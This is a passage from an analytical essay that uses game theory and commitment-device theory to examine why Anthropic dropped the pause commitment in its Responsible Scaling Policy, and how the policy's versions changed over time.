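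The commitment had lost part of its purpose. If Hubinger is right that scaling policies were valuable mainly because governments might turn them into regulation, and governments won't, then pausing would no longer lead to the regulation he had hoped for. But the company's other purpose, to avoid causing a catastrophe with its own models, was as important as ever.

The critics' case is strongest on foreseen temptation. Karnofsky complained that a pause would have badly damaged the company, but the commitment was supposed to withstand exactly that pressure. Holton adds that someone who drops a resolution because they have become convinced it rested on a false premise isn't weak-willed, even if the conviction is unreasonable, unless the conviction is a rationalisation caused by the temptation. One commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his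 wife, stood to become billionaires when Anthropic went public. This is a reason to check Karnofsky's arguments more carefully than he might, though it doesn't refute any of them.

The timing partly supports the view that Anthropic reasonably changed its mind. Karnofsky began arguing for the change a year before it happened, and three months before the company had put even its ASL-3 safeguards into effect. People usually rationalise when the temptation is already in front of them. He also refused to wait until just before a required pause, because he thought a change then would have encouraged other developers to drop their own safeguards. Yet he thought that point might come fairly soon, and the company had been under commercial pressure all year, so the long deliberation is only modest evidence that it was thinking clearly.

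Holton's theory therefore supports Anthropic's decision to redesign its thresholds and safeguards better than its decision to give up the commitment to pause. The difficulty of measuring risk is a good reason to change what triggers a pause, or how long one lasts. To show that the company was right to drop the commitment altogether, Karnofsky also needs his claim that other developers would have gone ahead regardless, leaving the world no safer.

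## The view that competition explains the conduct

If rival developers would have gone ahead regardless, Anthropic's character may have had little to do with what it did. Suppose Acme AI keeps its testing rule and holds back a model for a year, while its rival Bolt releases one just as good. Customers and investors move to Bolt, and so do engineers who want to work on the best models. After a few years, the leading companies are the ones that didn't wait, however sincere or strong-willed the others were.

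Karnofsky accepts a mild version of this claim. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that if Anthropic gave business needs almost no weight compared with reducing risk, it wouldn't be competitive, and its practices wouldn't suit other developers. He also doesn't believe a scaling policy will ever lead a frontier developer to slow down significantly on its own.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

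Suppose Acme and Bolt each decide every year whether to pause or continue. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with Acme's first.

| | Bolt pauses | Bolt continues |
|---|---|---|
| Acme pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Acme continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bolt pauses, Acme gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Bolt continues, Acme gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So continuing dominates pausing, meaning that it is better for Acme whatever Bolt does. The same is true for Bolt, so both continue and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company shows weakness of will, because a company with perfect self-control and the same preferences would make the same choice.

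The result can change if the companies expect to face the same choice every year. Suppose each announces that it will pause for as long as the other does, but will continue for ever if the other continues even once. By cheating, Bolt gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Let δ be the weight Bolt gives to next year compared with this one, so that the year after next has a weight of δ², and so on. Bolt has no reason to cheat if

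1 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2δ / (1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least one third. At exactly one third, all the later years together count for half as much as this year, so a loss of 2 in each of them cancels out the gain of 1.

Most companies give next year more than a third of the weight they give this year. But δ also has to reflect the chance that there will be another round worth playing. If Bolt thinks there is a 70% chance that this year's model will settle the race for good, it should give next year a weight of at most 0.3, and the threat won't deter it. The threat also depends on Acme finding out if Bolt cheats.

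Permanent retaliation is a drastic response to what might have been a mistake, and a company could instead copy its rival's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a race game in which unsafe development brings a higher payoff in every round, but a winner who has developed unsafely may lose everything at the end. The paper reports a model by Domingos and Han in which successful strategies spread through a population of players. When the chance of losing everything is at most 10%, the most common strategy is always to develop unsafely. When it can be as high as 90%, the most common strategy is to start safely and then copy the rival.

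### A rival that would rather race

Now suppose Bolt is a year behind Acme. A joint pause would leave Bolt in second place, so it would rather both companies continued. Acme's preferences are unchanged.

| | Bolt pauses | Bolt continues |
|---|---|---|
| Acme pauses | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |
| Acme continues | 4, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Acme threatens to continue forever, it offers Bolt 3 a year instead of 1. Patience doesn't help, because the more Bolt cares about the future, the more it wants the race. No other threat within this game would work better, since Bolt gets at least 3 a year by continuing, whatever Acme does. Acme can only choose between continuing, which gives it 1, and pausing alone, which gives it 0.

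When someone asked whether Anthropic was signalling that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, Karnofsky replied that the present race isn't one. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders, which he doesn't name, would see another developer's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". This doesn't quite prove his point, because a company in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma also gains by continuing when its rival pauses. His point depends on whether these companies would turn down a pause that applied to everyone. Karnofsky seems to think they would, since he finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would match a slowdown by Anthropic, and he doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem.

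The heads of two leading developers have said they would prefer a joint pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026, a month before Karnofsky's post. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These answers committed neither man to anything, since nobody was offering such a pause. If they were sincere, the first table describes their two companies fairly well. But Karnofsky may have had other companies in mind, and one determined rival near the front could make the others continue.

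Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a similar problem between two states, one of which may be ahead, that could build AI far more capable than people. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are level, both race when they fear catastrophe less than defeat, and both pause when they fear it much more. There is also a range in which each would pause if it trusted the other to. In a further case, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Bolt in the second table is such a laggard. On their account, it would be more willing to pause if it feared catastrophe more, or if winning the race brought a smaller advantage.

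### Models of a race that can end in disaster

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early mathematical model of an AI race. Developers in the model choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model shows that competition leads developers to neglect safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. But each developer chooses only once, so none of them can respond when another slows down.

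Fudenberg and Koh allow for such responses. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same speed and can't restart once they stop. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Further development also brings a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Only development creates this risk, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep selling what they have.

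Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 5% if its rival stood still. The firm should continue if that month carries a 3% risk of disaster, but not if it carries a 6% risk. Once the risk outweighs the gain, a firm that stops can expect its rival to see this and stop too, because the rival no longer has enough to gain by going on alone. So if each firm can see immediately what the other does, neither goes beyond this point, though competition may take them further than a monopolist would go.

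This reassuring result depends on information and trust. If firms are slow to find out that a rival has stopped, both may race until the disaster happens, because a firm that stopped would lose too much ground before its rival followed. Faster detection rules this out, though each firm would still prefer to stop second. If a firm also thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, disaster is certain when trust is too low. Better monitoring can also do harm, since a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is more tempted to wait and see. In one numerical example, once detection reaches a certain speed, the firms can no longer stop together, and detection has to become about four times faster still before it is worth stopping first.

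A rational rival can behave like the crazy type. Bolt in the second table also never stops, because it prefers the race.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed, pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the risk may grow the further ahead the firm gets. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research, which the paper calls pacing.

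Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 10%, and a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 6%. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and exceeding the safe level carries the same yearly risk however far a firm goes beyond it. If both firms race instead of pacing, they move twice as fast, and each one's profits grow by about 2 percentage points more a year. They would therefore both rather race if the risk is below 2% a year, and in the main model no promise to pace can last. Above 2%, both would rather pace. But a leader that slows to the safe speed while its rival races forgoes about 5% a year in profits, because it loses half its own progress. So when the risk is between 2% and 5%, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 5%, racing is no longer stable, because a leader would rather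 slow down for a time even if its rival keeps racing.

The paper also examines the threat of permanent retaliation. As long as the risk isn't too high, this threat can sustain pacing if and only if each firm prefers pacing together to racing together. The two tables differ in whether this condition holds. The firms don't need a minimum level of patience, because each sees at once when the other speeds up, so cheating brings no profit before the retaliation begins.

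Real developers can hide their progress because they use new models internally before releasing them. With the numbers above, a firm that raced in secret for six months would gain a lead of three months' full-speed work over a rival that was pacing. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the more it gains by cheating, and if rivals take too long to find out, pacing becomes impossible at moderate levels of risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms might therefore benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. Their conclusion differs from the 2016 result that information about rivals is dangerous because firms in the newer model can respond to what they learn by retaliating or slowing down.

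The pacing strategy also helps a company that is behind, because the leader slows down or pauses while the follower catches up, and then they proceed together. This might satisfy Bolt if it objects to a joint pause only because it would be stuck in second place. But the leader has to give up its advantage, and it will do so only if safety research isn't too far behind.

Both papers assume that the firms know the risk and agree about it. Karnofsky's account of the "grey zone" suggests that real developers don't. In the example above, a developer that puts the yearly risk at 1% wants to race, while one that puts it at 3% prefers to pace. The two could disagree about which game they are playing without either being reckless by its own standards.

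In both models, the risk also depends only on the most advanced firm. If Acme and Bolt are level and Bolt continues, the danger is the same whether or not Acme stops. This fits the claim that a lone pause achieves nothing, but AI risk may not work this way. If Acme's model and Bolt's each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75% if both firms continue and 5% if Acme pauses. On this assumption, Anthropic's 2023 view that its rivals' risks didn't excuse its own makes sense.

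The firms in these models also care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to the harm to everyone else. So even in a race, a company's values can affect how much risk it takes, though they matter less when a rival would continue regardless of what the company did.

### Whether pressure excuses

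Competitive pressure can affect a company's choice in different ways, not all of which excuse it. Pressure may change what the company has most reason to do. If Anthropic would have lost its influence by pausing and made nobody safer, and it continued because it believed this, then it acted on its own judgement. Continuing would then be justified and need no excuse. But the company would have to be right about its rivals and, as Holton's theory implies, to have reached this view for better reasons than the pressure itself.

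Pressure may also stop a company from doing what it still thinks best. Whether this is weakness or compulsion depends, as with Silver's nail-biter, on how far the company could have resisted. Releasing a new model is close to compulsion if the developer could not otherwise pay its staff next month, and much closer to weakness if it would otherwise miss its growth target.

If a court had ordered Acme to stop training models, the company would presumably have obeyed, at great expense. So Acme was able to stop, though perhaps not without losing its place at the front of the field. A company can give up that place, and its reluctance to do so doesn't compel it to continue. The comparison isn't perfect, because investors may forgive a delay that a court has ordered but replace directors who choose one. If the new directors would resume training the next day, the pressure is hard for the company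 to resist even if each of the original directors could have resisted it.

How far a company can resist competitive pressure depends on how much it has to give up. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says it paused training its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI could evidently withstand that pause, but this doesn't show that it could withstand one lasting years. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic's judgements about its models stayed reasonable, its staff resisted the pressure to play down the risks, though a pause would have been far harder for them.

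Developers also help to create the race they use as an excuse. Each new model from Acme gives Bolt a reason to hurry, and Bolt's response puts the same pressure on Acme. A drunk driver can't excuse a crash by blaming his slow reactions, because he is responsible for them. Similarly, a company that joined the race knowing how it would feel to fall behind can't treat the pressure as something that merely happened to it. This applies most strongly to the leaders, who do most to set the pace. A small developer can more justifiably say that the race would be much the same without it. If every developer says this, either some of them are wrong about their influence or they are together causing harm that none of them could prevent alone.

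The excuse is also more convincing from a company that has tried to change the conditions it complains about. METR's post introducing scaling policies, which Karnofsky quotes, allowed developers to keep scaling because of their rivals. But they were supposed to exhaust the alternatives first, including "advocating intensively for regulatory action", and to tell their staff, board and governments that scaling was no longer safe.

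### Attempts at joint restraint

A developer that is afraid of pausing alone can promise to pause if the others do. This promise carries little risk, because the developer never has to pause while a rival continues. But if Acme and Bolt each promise to pause if the other does, both can continue without breaking their promises. For either to pause, one has to go first, or they have to agree on a date and a way to check. A company that doesn't intend to pause can also make the promise safely if it expects the others never to pause.

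Anthropic's current policy includes conditional promises of this kind. Karnofsky describes them as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and not a serious attempt to solve a coordination problem. He says it is very hard to know competitors' safeguards or the capabilities of the models they use internally or are still training. He was therefore reluctant to make the promises stricter, because Anthropic might then have to pause when nobody thought pausing was a good idea.

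By the autumn of 2026, the leading developers were openly discussing joint restraint. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

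Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. A shared measure could make it easier for developers to see when a rival speeds up, which they must be able to do for a threat of retaliation to work. But as Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without a penalty, the agreement would restrain only developers that already preferred a joint slowdown to a race.

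Anthropic replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought that limits on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. If so, a developer could stay within the limit and still race. This problem doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because each firm's progress is a single number that both sides accept.

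American antitrust law is another obstacle, since it restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

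If the subscribers win, a developer will take a risk by saying publicly that it will slow down if its rivals do. But customers have some reason to be suspicious of such statements, because companies that slow down together face less competition and can spend less on research, whether or not their models are dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that even a slowdown imposed by government could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A safety agreement would look less like a cartel if somebody other than the developers set the limits, and if a newcomer that met the same safety conditions were free to overtake them.

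## What makes a commitment binding

Something has to stop a developer from backing out of a promise, whether it made the promise alone or agreed with other developers to slow down together. The four views differ on whether a company can bind itself. A weak-willed company may sincerely want to be bound and need only a good commitment device. A company that never meant its promise will avoid any device that works. If a company changes its mind for good reasons, a device could force it to do the wrong thing. If it is in a race, binding it alone may just let a rival take the lead. Economists and political theorists have learned a good deal about when such devices work, though mostly for individuals and governments.

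### Ulysses and the mast

Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can safely hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his definition, which Verbeek restates in *Rational Self-Commitment*, people bind themselves when they act now to remove an option they would otherwise have later, and when doing so is easier than resisting the temptation unaided.

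*Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of Elster's later book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), lists other devices. People can make an option more expensive, make it available only after a delay, or keep themselves from finding out about it. To protect its testing rule, Acme AI could deposit money that it would lose by launching early, require three months' notice before anyone changes the rule, or keep sales forecasts from its directors until the tests are over.

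Verbeek thinks a decision can bind without a commitment device. In his example, Ulysses is walking home from the office to have dinner with Penelope and has to pass a bar called the Sirens. He expects that when his friends call him over, he will prefer to join them. Elster would advise him to take another route. Verbeek thinks Ulysses can simply decide to go home, because the decision makes it irrational, though not impossible, to reopen the question without new information. This is close to Holton's view of resolutions.

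In Verbeek's view, the decision is reasonable because Ulysses has grounds to distrust the judgement he will make outside the bar. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but has noticed that slightly older boys don't. Mark also expects to change his mind, but he shouldn't try to bind his older self because he has no reason to think that self will be mistaken. By the same reasoning, a company should bind its later self only if it expects its later judgement to be worse, not just different. Acme's directors have good reason to expect this if they will be deciding on a launch in the week that a rival releases a better model, but less reason if they will know much more about the risks by then.

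Even if Verbeek is right about Ulysses, outsiders can see a deposit or a contract, but they can't see whether a company has made such a decision.

### Binding other people

Elster came to doubt that constitutions have much in common with Ulysses tying himself to the mast. Many writers had described them as devices that protect a nation from its own predictable mistakes. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) says he changed his mind largely because his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had objected that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He points out that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

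When a company's board adopts a testing rule, the rule binds the engineers and the head of releases. But it doesn't bind the board if the board can suspend it with a vote. The rule may still be useful, since managers with launch bonuses are probably more tempted to break it than directors are. But it gives outsiders more reason to trust the staff than to trust the board.

*Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis from York University in Canada, discusses two general objections to constitutional precommitment, the "non-bindingness problem" and the "binding-others problem". For a company, the first would be that it can undo any rule it makes for itself, and the second that the rule mostly restrains people who never chose it. The thesis replies that whether someone is committed is often outside their own control. This reply fits companies fairly well, since whether Acme is committed would then depend less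 on its directors' determination than on what other people can do if the directors give way.

### Gaining by giving up options

A company might accept real restraints because they can make it better off. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

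Schelling describes a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but is afraid the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. If the prisoner has done something he could be blackmailed for, he can confess it to the kidnapper, who can then safely release him. Companies have an easier solution, because the law lets other people sue them. Schelling points out that this "right to be sued" is the power to make a promise, since few people would lend to a company they couldn't take to court.

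Precommitment can also make a race worse. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other sees this, the other has to give way. Bolt, Acme's rival, could sign contracts that would ruin it if it delayed a launch, and then tell Acme that any slowing down is up to Acme. If Acme has signed similar contracts, neither company can delay without being ruined.

Schelling suggests that parties who distrust each other should divide a large exchange into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the whole sum, but if they take turns paying small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. Acme and Bolt could likewise pause for a week at a time, although this works only if each can see that the other has stopped.

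In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1985) applies the old practice of exchanging hostages to modern business. He models a buyer who orders a part that the supplier can make most cheaply with specialised machinery. The supplier has to buy the machinery before the buyer knows whether it will need the part. Suppose the machinery costs $15 and has no other use, making the part costs another $20, and the part's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

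If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, and the buyer cancels half the time. If the buyer instead hands over a $15 hostage, which the supplier keeps after a cancellation, the supplier can break even at $35. The buyer then goes ahead whenever the part is worth more than $20, which is exactly when the part is worth making. Counting the hostages it sometimes loses, the buyer gains $17 on average instead of $12.50.

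A researcher who turns down other work to join Acme because of its testing rule is in much the same position as the supplier. Acme should find such people easier to recruit if it would lose something valuable by dropping the rule. But it has to choose carefully who holds that hostage, because the holder might contrive a breach to keep it. Williamson notes that a king who loves his two daughters equally would do better to offer the ugly one as a hostage. Her captor would presumably be less tempted to keep her, but would also get less compensation if the king broke his word.

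### Present bias

Suppose Acme can release an AI model that would produce a benefit of 60 this quarter and a harm of 100 next quarter, on a scale that includes everything Acme cares about. Acme gives full weight to the present and half weight to anything later, which economists call present bias. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) uses an economic model of this kind to study people who save too little.

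| When Acme considers the release | Benefit | Harm | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | ½ × 60 = 30 | ½ × 100 = 50 | −20 |
| On the day | 60 | ½ × 100 = 50 | +10 |

Before the release date, both the benefit and the harm lie in the future, so Acme halves both and decides not to release the model. On the release date, only the harm is still in the future, so Acme halves only the harm and releases the model, even though it has learned nothing new about it.

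An immediate penalty of more than 10 would prevent the release. But if the penalty is damage to Acme's reputation that arrives a quarter later, Acme will count only half of it, so the damage has to exceed 20. If there is also only an even chance that anyone will notice the breach, the damage has to exceed 40. When Acme plans ahead, it should be willing to accept penalties of this size, because it expects them to prevent the release and so expects never to incur them.

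Acme could also keep its commitment without a penalty by making the final decision a quarter early, when releasing the model still looks like a loss of 20. This works only if nobody can reopen the decision on the planned release date.

### Promises that become worth breaking

A plan can also fail when its maker has no bias. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) consider a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. The government says it won't build dams there, but if people build houses anyway, its best option is to protect them, and everyone knows this. So people build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone use it freely, but if inventors expected this, they would invent less.

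Economists call such plans time-inconsistent because they are best for their maker when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry them out. Kydland and Prescott write that the failure is "not due to myopia", since the government considers the whole future at every step. But by the time it decides about the dams, people have already built their houses, so it ignores how their expectations of its decision influenced them. This can happen without greed or conflict. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that it can happen even in a society whose households all have the same tastes.

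Suppose Acme now weights the future fully, and promises never to release a certain kind of model. If researchers and critics believe the promise, their trust is worth 50 to Acme. Releasing such a model later would be worth 20, after counting all its consequences, including lost trust. If Acme wins trust, it gets 50 by keeping the promise and 70 by breaking it. But if people foresee that Acme will break the promise, they won't trust it, and it will get only the 20 from the release, so it would be better off if it were unable to break its word.

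The two problems need different remedies. Deciding early helps the biased company because it then weighs the benefit and harm equally. Neither deciding early nor more self-control helps the unbiased company, which gains 20 by breaking its promise whether it decides on the day or a quarter before, as long as people already trust it. This company needs to face an extra loss of more than 20, though the loss can come a quarter later because an unbiased company still gives it full weight. The people it wants to convince also need to know about the loss before they rely on the promise. A secret deposit would therefore win nobody's trust, even though it could restrain a biased company quite well.

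A real developer may have both problems, and outsiders usually can't tell how much of each, so it makes sense for them to look for penalties that are prompt and public.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest that outsiders have more reason to believe a commitment if it meets five conditions:

- Other people can verify whether the event that triggers it has happened.
- Backing out has a cost, and the cost arrives soon enough to matter to whoever is tempted.
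- Someone whom the tempted party doesn't control enforces it.
- The tempted party can't amend the rule alone.
- There is room to change course for good reasons.

A verifiable trigger makes it harder to pretend that the time to act hasn't come. Schelling advises anyone who makes a threat to leave as little as possible to judgement, because when the time comes, both sides will want an excuse to avoid it. He gives the example of the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But the agency hadn't fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the announcement wasn't credible.

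Schelling accepts that a precise trigger may have to be somewhat arbitrary. For example, a rule might punish people for carrying weapons when the real concern is their use. "Acme won't sell dangerous models" lets Acme decide what is dangerous, whereas anyone with access to the records can check whether it tested a model for 42 days. But Acme might spend the 42 days on useless tests.

The present-bias example shows why the penalty for backing out must come soon enough to affect the decision. Many developers rely mainly on their reputations, which work as a commitment device only if monitoring is accurate and the players are patient, as Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall*. Executives who expect to leave before the damage is done may not be patient. Somebody must also be willing to impose the penalty. Schelling thinks a series of small penalties is often more believable than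 one enormous one, since a government that would never end all aid to an ally might well cut it a little after each misuse. A moderate fine for every missing day of testing might therefore deter Acme better than a threat to close it down.

An enforcer needs to be independent in its incentives as well as on paper. In Schelling's house example, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party would probably accept, because he gets nothing if there is no sale. Schelling imagines institutions that would avoid this because their business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating. Williamson worries instead that the holder of a hostage may profit from a breach. Inspectors paid by Acme may overlook violations, but a charity due to receive Acme's deposit might be too eager to find them.

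Even an honest enforcer can't hold Acme to a rule that Acme can rewrite the day before a launch. Schelling mentions a Yale rule that barred instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. The rule protected the instructors because pleading with them was pointless. Kydland and Prescott suggest simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and a slow process for changing them except in emergencies. Congress might, for example, pass economic rules that take effect only after two years.

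Such a delay would help with both problems. A biased company gains nothing today by weakening a rule that will stay in force for another two years. An unbiased company can't exploit trust as easily, because people have time to leave or resume their criticism before the change takes effect.

### Rigidity and flexibility

The conditions that make a commitment hard to escape also make it hard to abandon for good reasons. A trigger that anyone can verify can't depend on facts that only insiders understand. A prompt penalty applies to justified breaches too. An outside enforcer may know too little to tell whether the company has learned something that justifies a breach or is making an excuse. A rule that the company can't amend stays in force even when it turns out to be a mistake.

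*Ulysses Unbound*, Elster's chapter on constitutions, quotes Spinoza on the ancient Persian kings, who had no power to repeal established laws. Spinoza's source is chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel, in which jealous officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree that nobody may pray to anyone but him for thirty days. They then catch Daniel praying to God. Darius spends the rest of the day trying to save him, but he can't change his own law and has to have Daniel thrown to the lions.

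Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who told them to ignore him or the one who now tells them to untie him. The usual answer is the earlier Ulysses, because he was calm. But if he sees a rock ahead from the mast, the rowers can't hear his warning, because the wax that protects them from the song also blocks his voice.

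A penalty leaves a company freer to act on good reasons than a prohibition does. Suppose the harm from a release by the biased Acme is always 100 but the benefit varies. By its own advance judgement, Acme should release a model only if the benefit is more than 100. On the day, it counts the harm as 50, so it will release anything with a benefit above 50. An immediate penalty of 50 corrects this exactly. Acme still has to pay when a release is justified, but it can go ahead. If the harm also varies, the right penalty is half the harm, so whoever sets it has to know how much harm there would be.

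Amador and colleagues show that the conflict comes from facts that only one side can see. They consider someone who is tempted to spend too much but may also discover a real need for the money. If outsiders could verify the need, a contract could allow for it, and there would be no trade-off. Since they can't, any freedom that lets the person meet a real need also lets them give in to temptation. Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always imposes a minimum level of savings, however great a need the person claims, because anyone claiming the greatest possible need would be asking to spend more than they would have approved in advance. The stronger the temptation, compared with how much real needs vary, the less freedom the person should have.

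For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a minimum set of safeguards that no argument could justify reducing, with discretion about everything above it. Acme might commit itself to at least four weeks of testing and decide case by case whether to do more. This approach is harder to apply to a pause, because making a pause almost optional would defeat its purpose. Someone must also choose the minimum in advance, and Karnofsky complained that people had chosen the old security standards badly.

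Another approach is to let the company depart from its commitment only with an outsider's approval. Williamson argues that long contracts are always incomplete, because the parties fail to foresee some events and plan poorly for others. He suggests that they resolve these problems with the help of knowledgeable third parties, such as arbitrators. An arbitrator could let Acme shorten its tests to correct a fault that was harming hospital patients, and make it wait when its only reason was a rival's launch. But the arbitrator would need to understand Acme's models, and most people with that knowledge work for a developer or might want to, so they may not be impartial. The emergency exception that Kydland and Prescott allow has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as an emergency, and if Acme decides, it will often see a rival's launch as one.

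## Scaling policies as commitment devices

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In December 2026, it still listed the ninth, version 3.4, as current. Anthropic's board could approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors.

So Anthropic was never irrevocably bound by its scaling policy. But breaking a rule can still harm the company while the rule is in force, and rewriting it leaves a record. Outsiders can compare the versions to see which promises the company retained as its models approached the thresholds.

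### The pause and its escape clauses

In version 1.0, Anthropic described how a pause would work. It would test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of scale that counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the dangerous level. Because this sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that passed one round shouldn't reach the dangerous level before the next.

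If a model set off a warning before the next safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the warning was sound. If the test turned out to be too cautious, the company could replace it. Otherwise, it would resume training only when it had the safeguards. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the model's weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Acme AI, by contrast, didn't change its launch calendar.

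Anthropic could loosen these rules in response to a rival's behaviour only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards wouldn't have met this description. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

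Version 2.0, released in October 2024, made the escape clause much wider. As Williams and Freund recount, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve developers' policies, quotes the company's reasoning: if rivals lacked such safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act.

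In 2023, Anthropic refused to treat other developers' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. A new clause in a footnote nearly reversed that position, sixteen months before the company dropped its pause commitment.

Version 2.0 was stricter about uncertainty, requiring Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could make a positive case that the model was far enough below it. This rule later put the company in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, where it could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous.

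In other ways, the new version was looser. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, because they went out of date quickly, but this left outsiders with less to check. Early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running had previously triggered stronger safeguards, but now led only to further tests. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing its latest round three days late.

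If the safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve temporary measures they judged to be as good. If no such measures were adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from sale or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

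Two smaller revisions followed in 2025, shortly before the company put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't emerge in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

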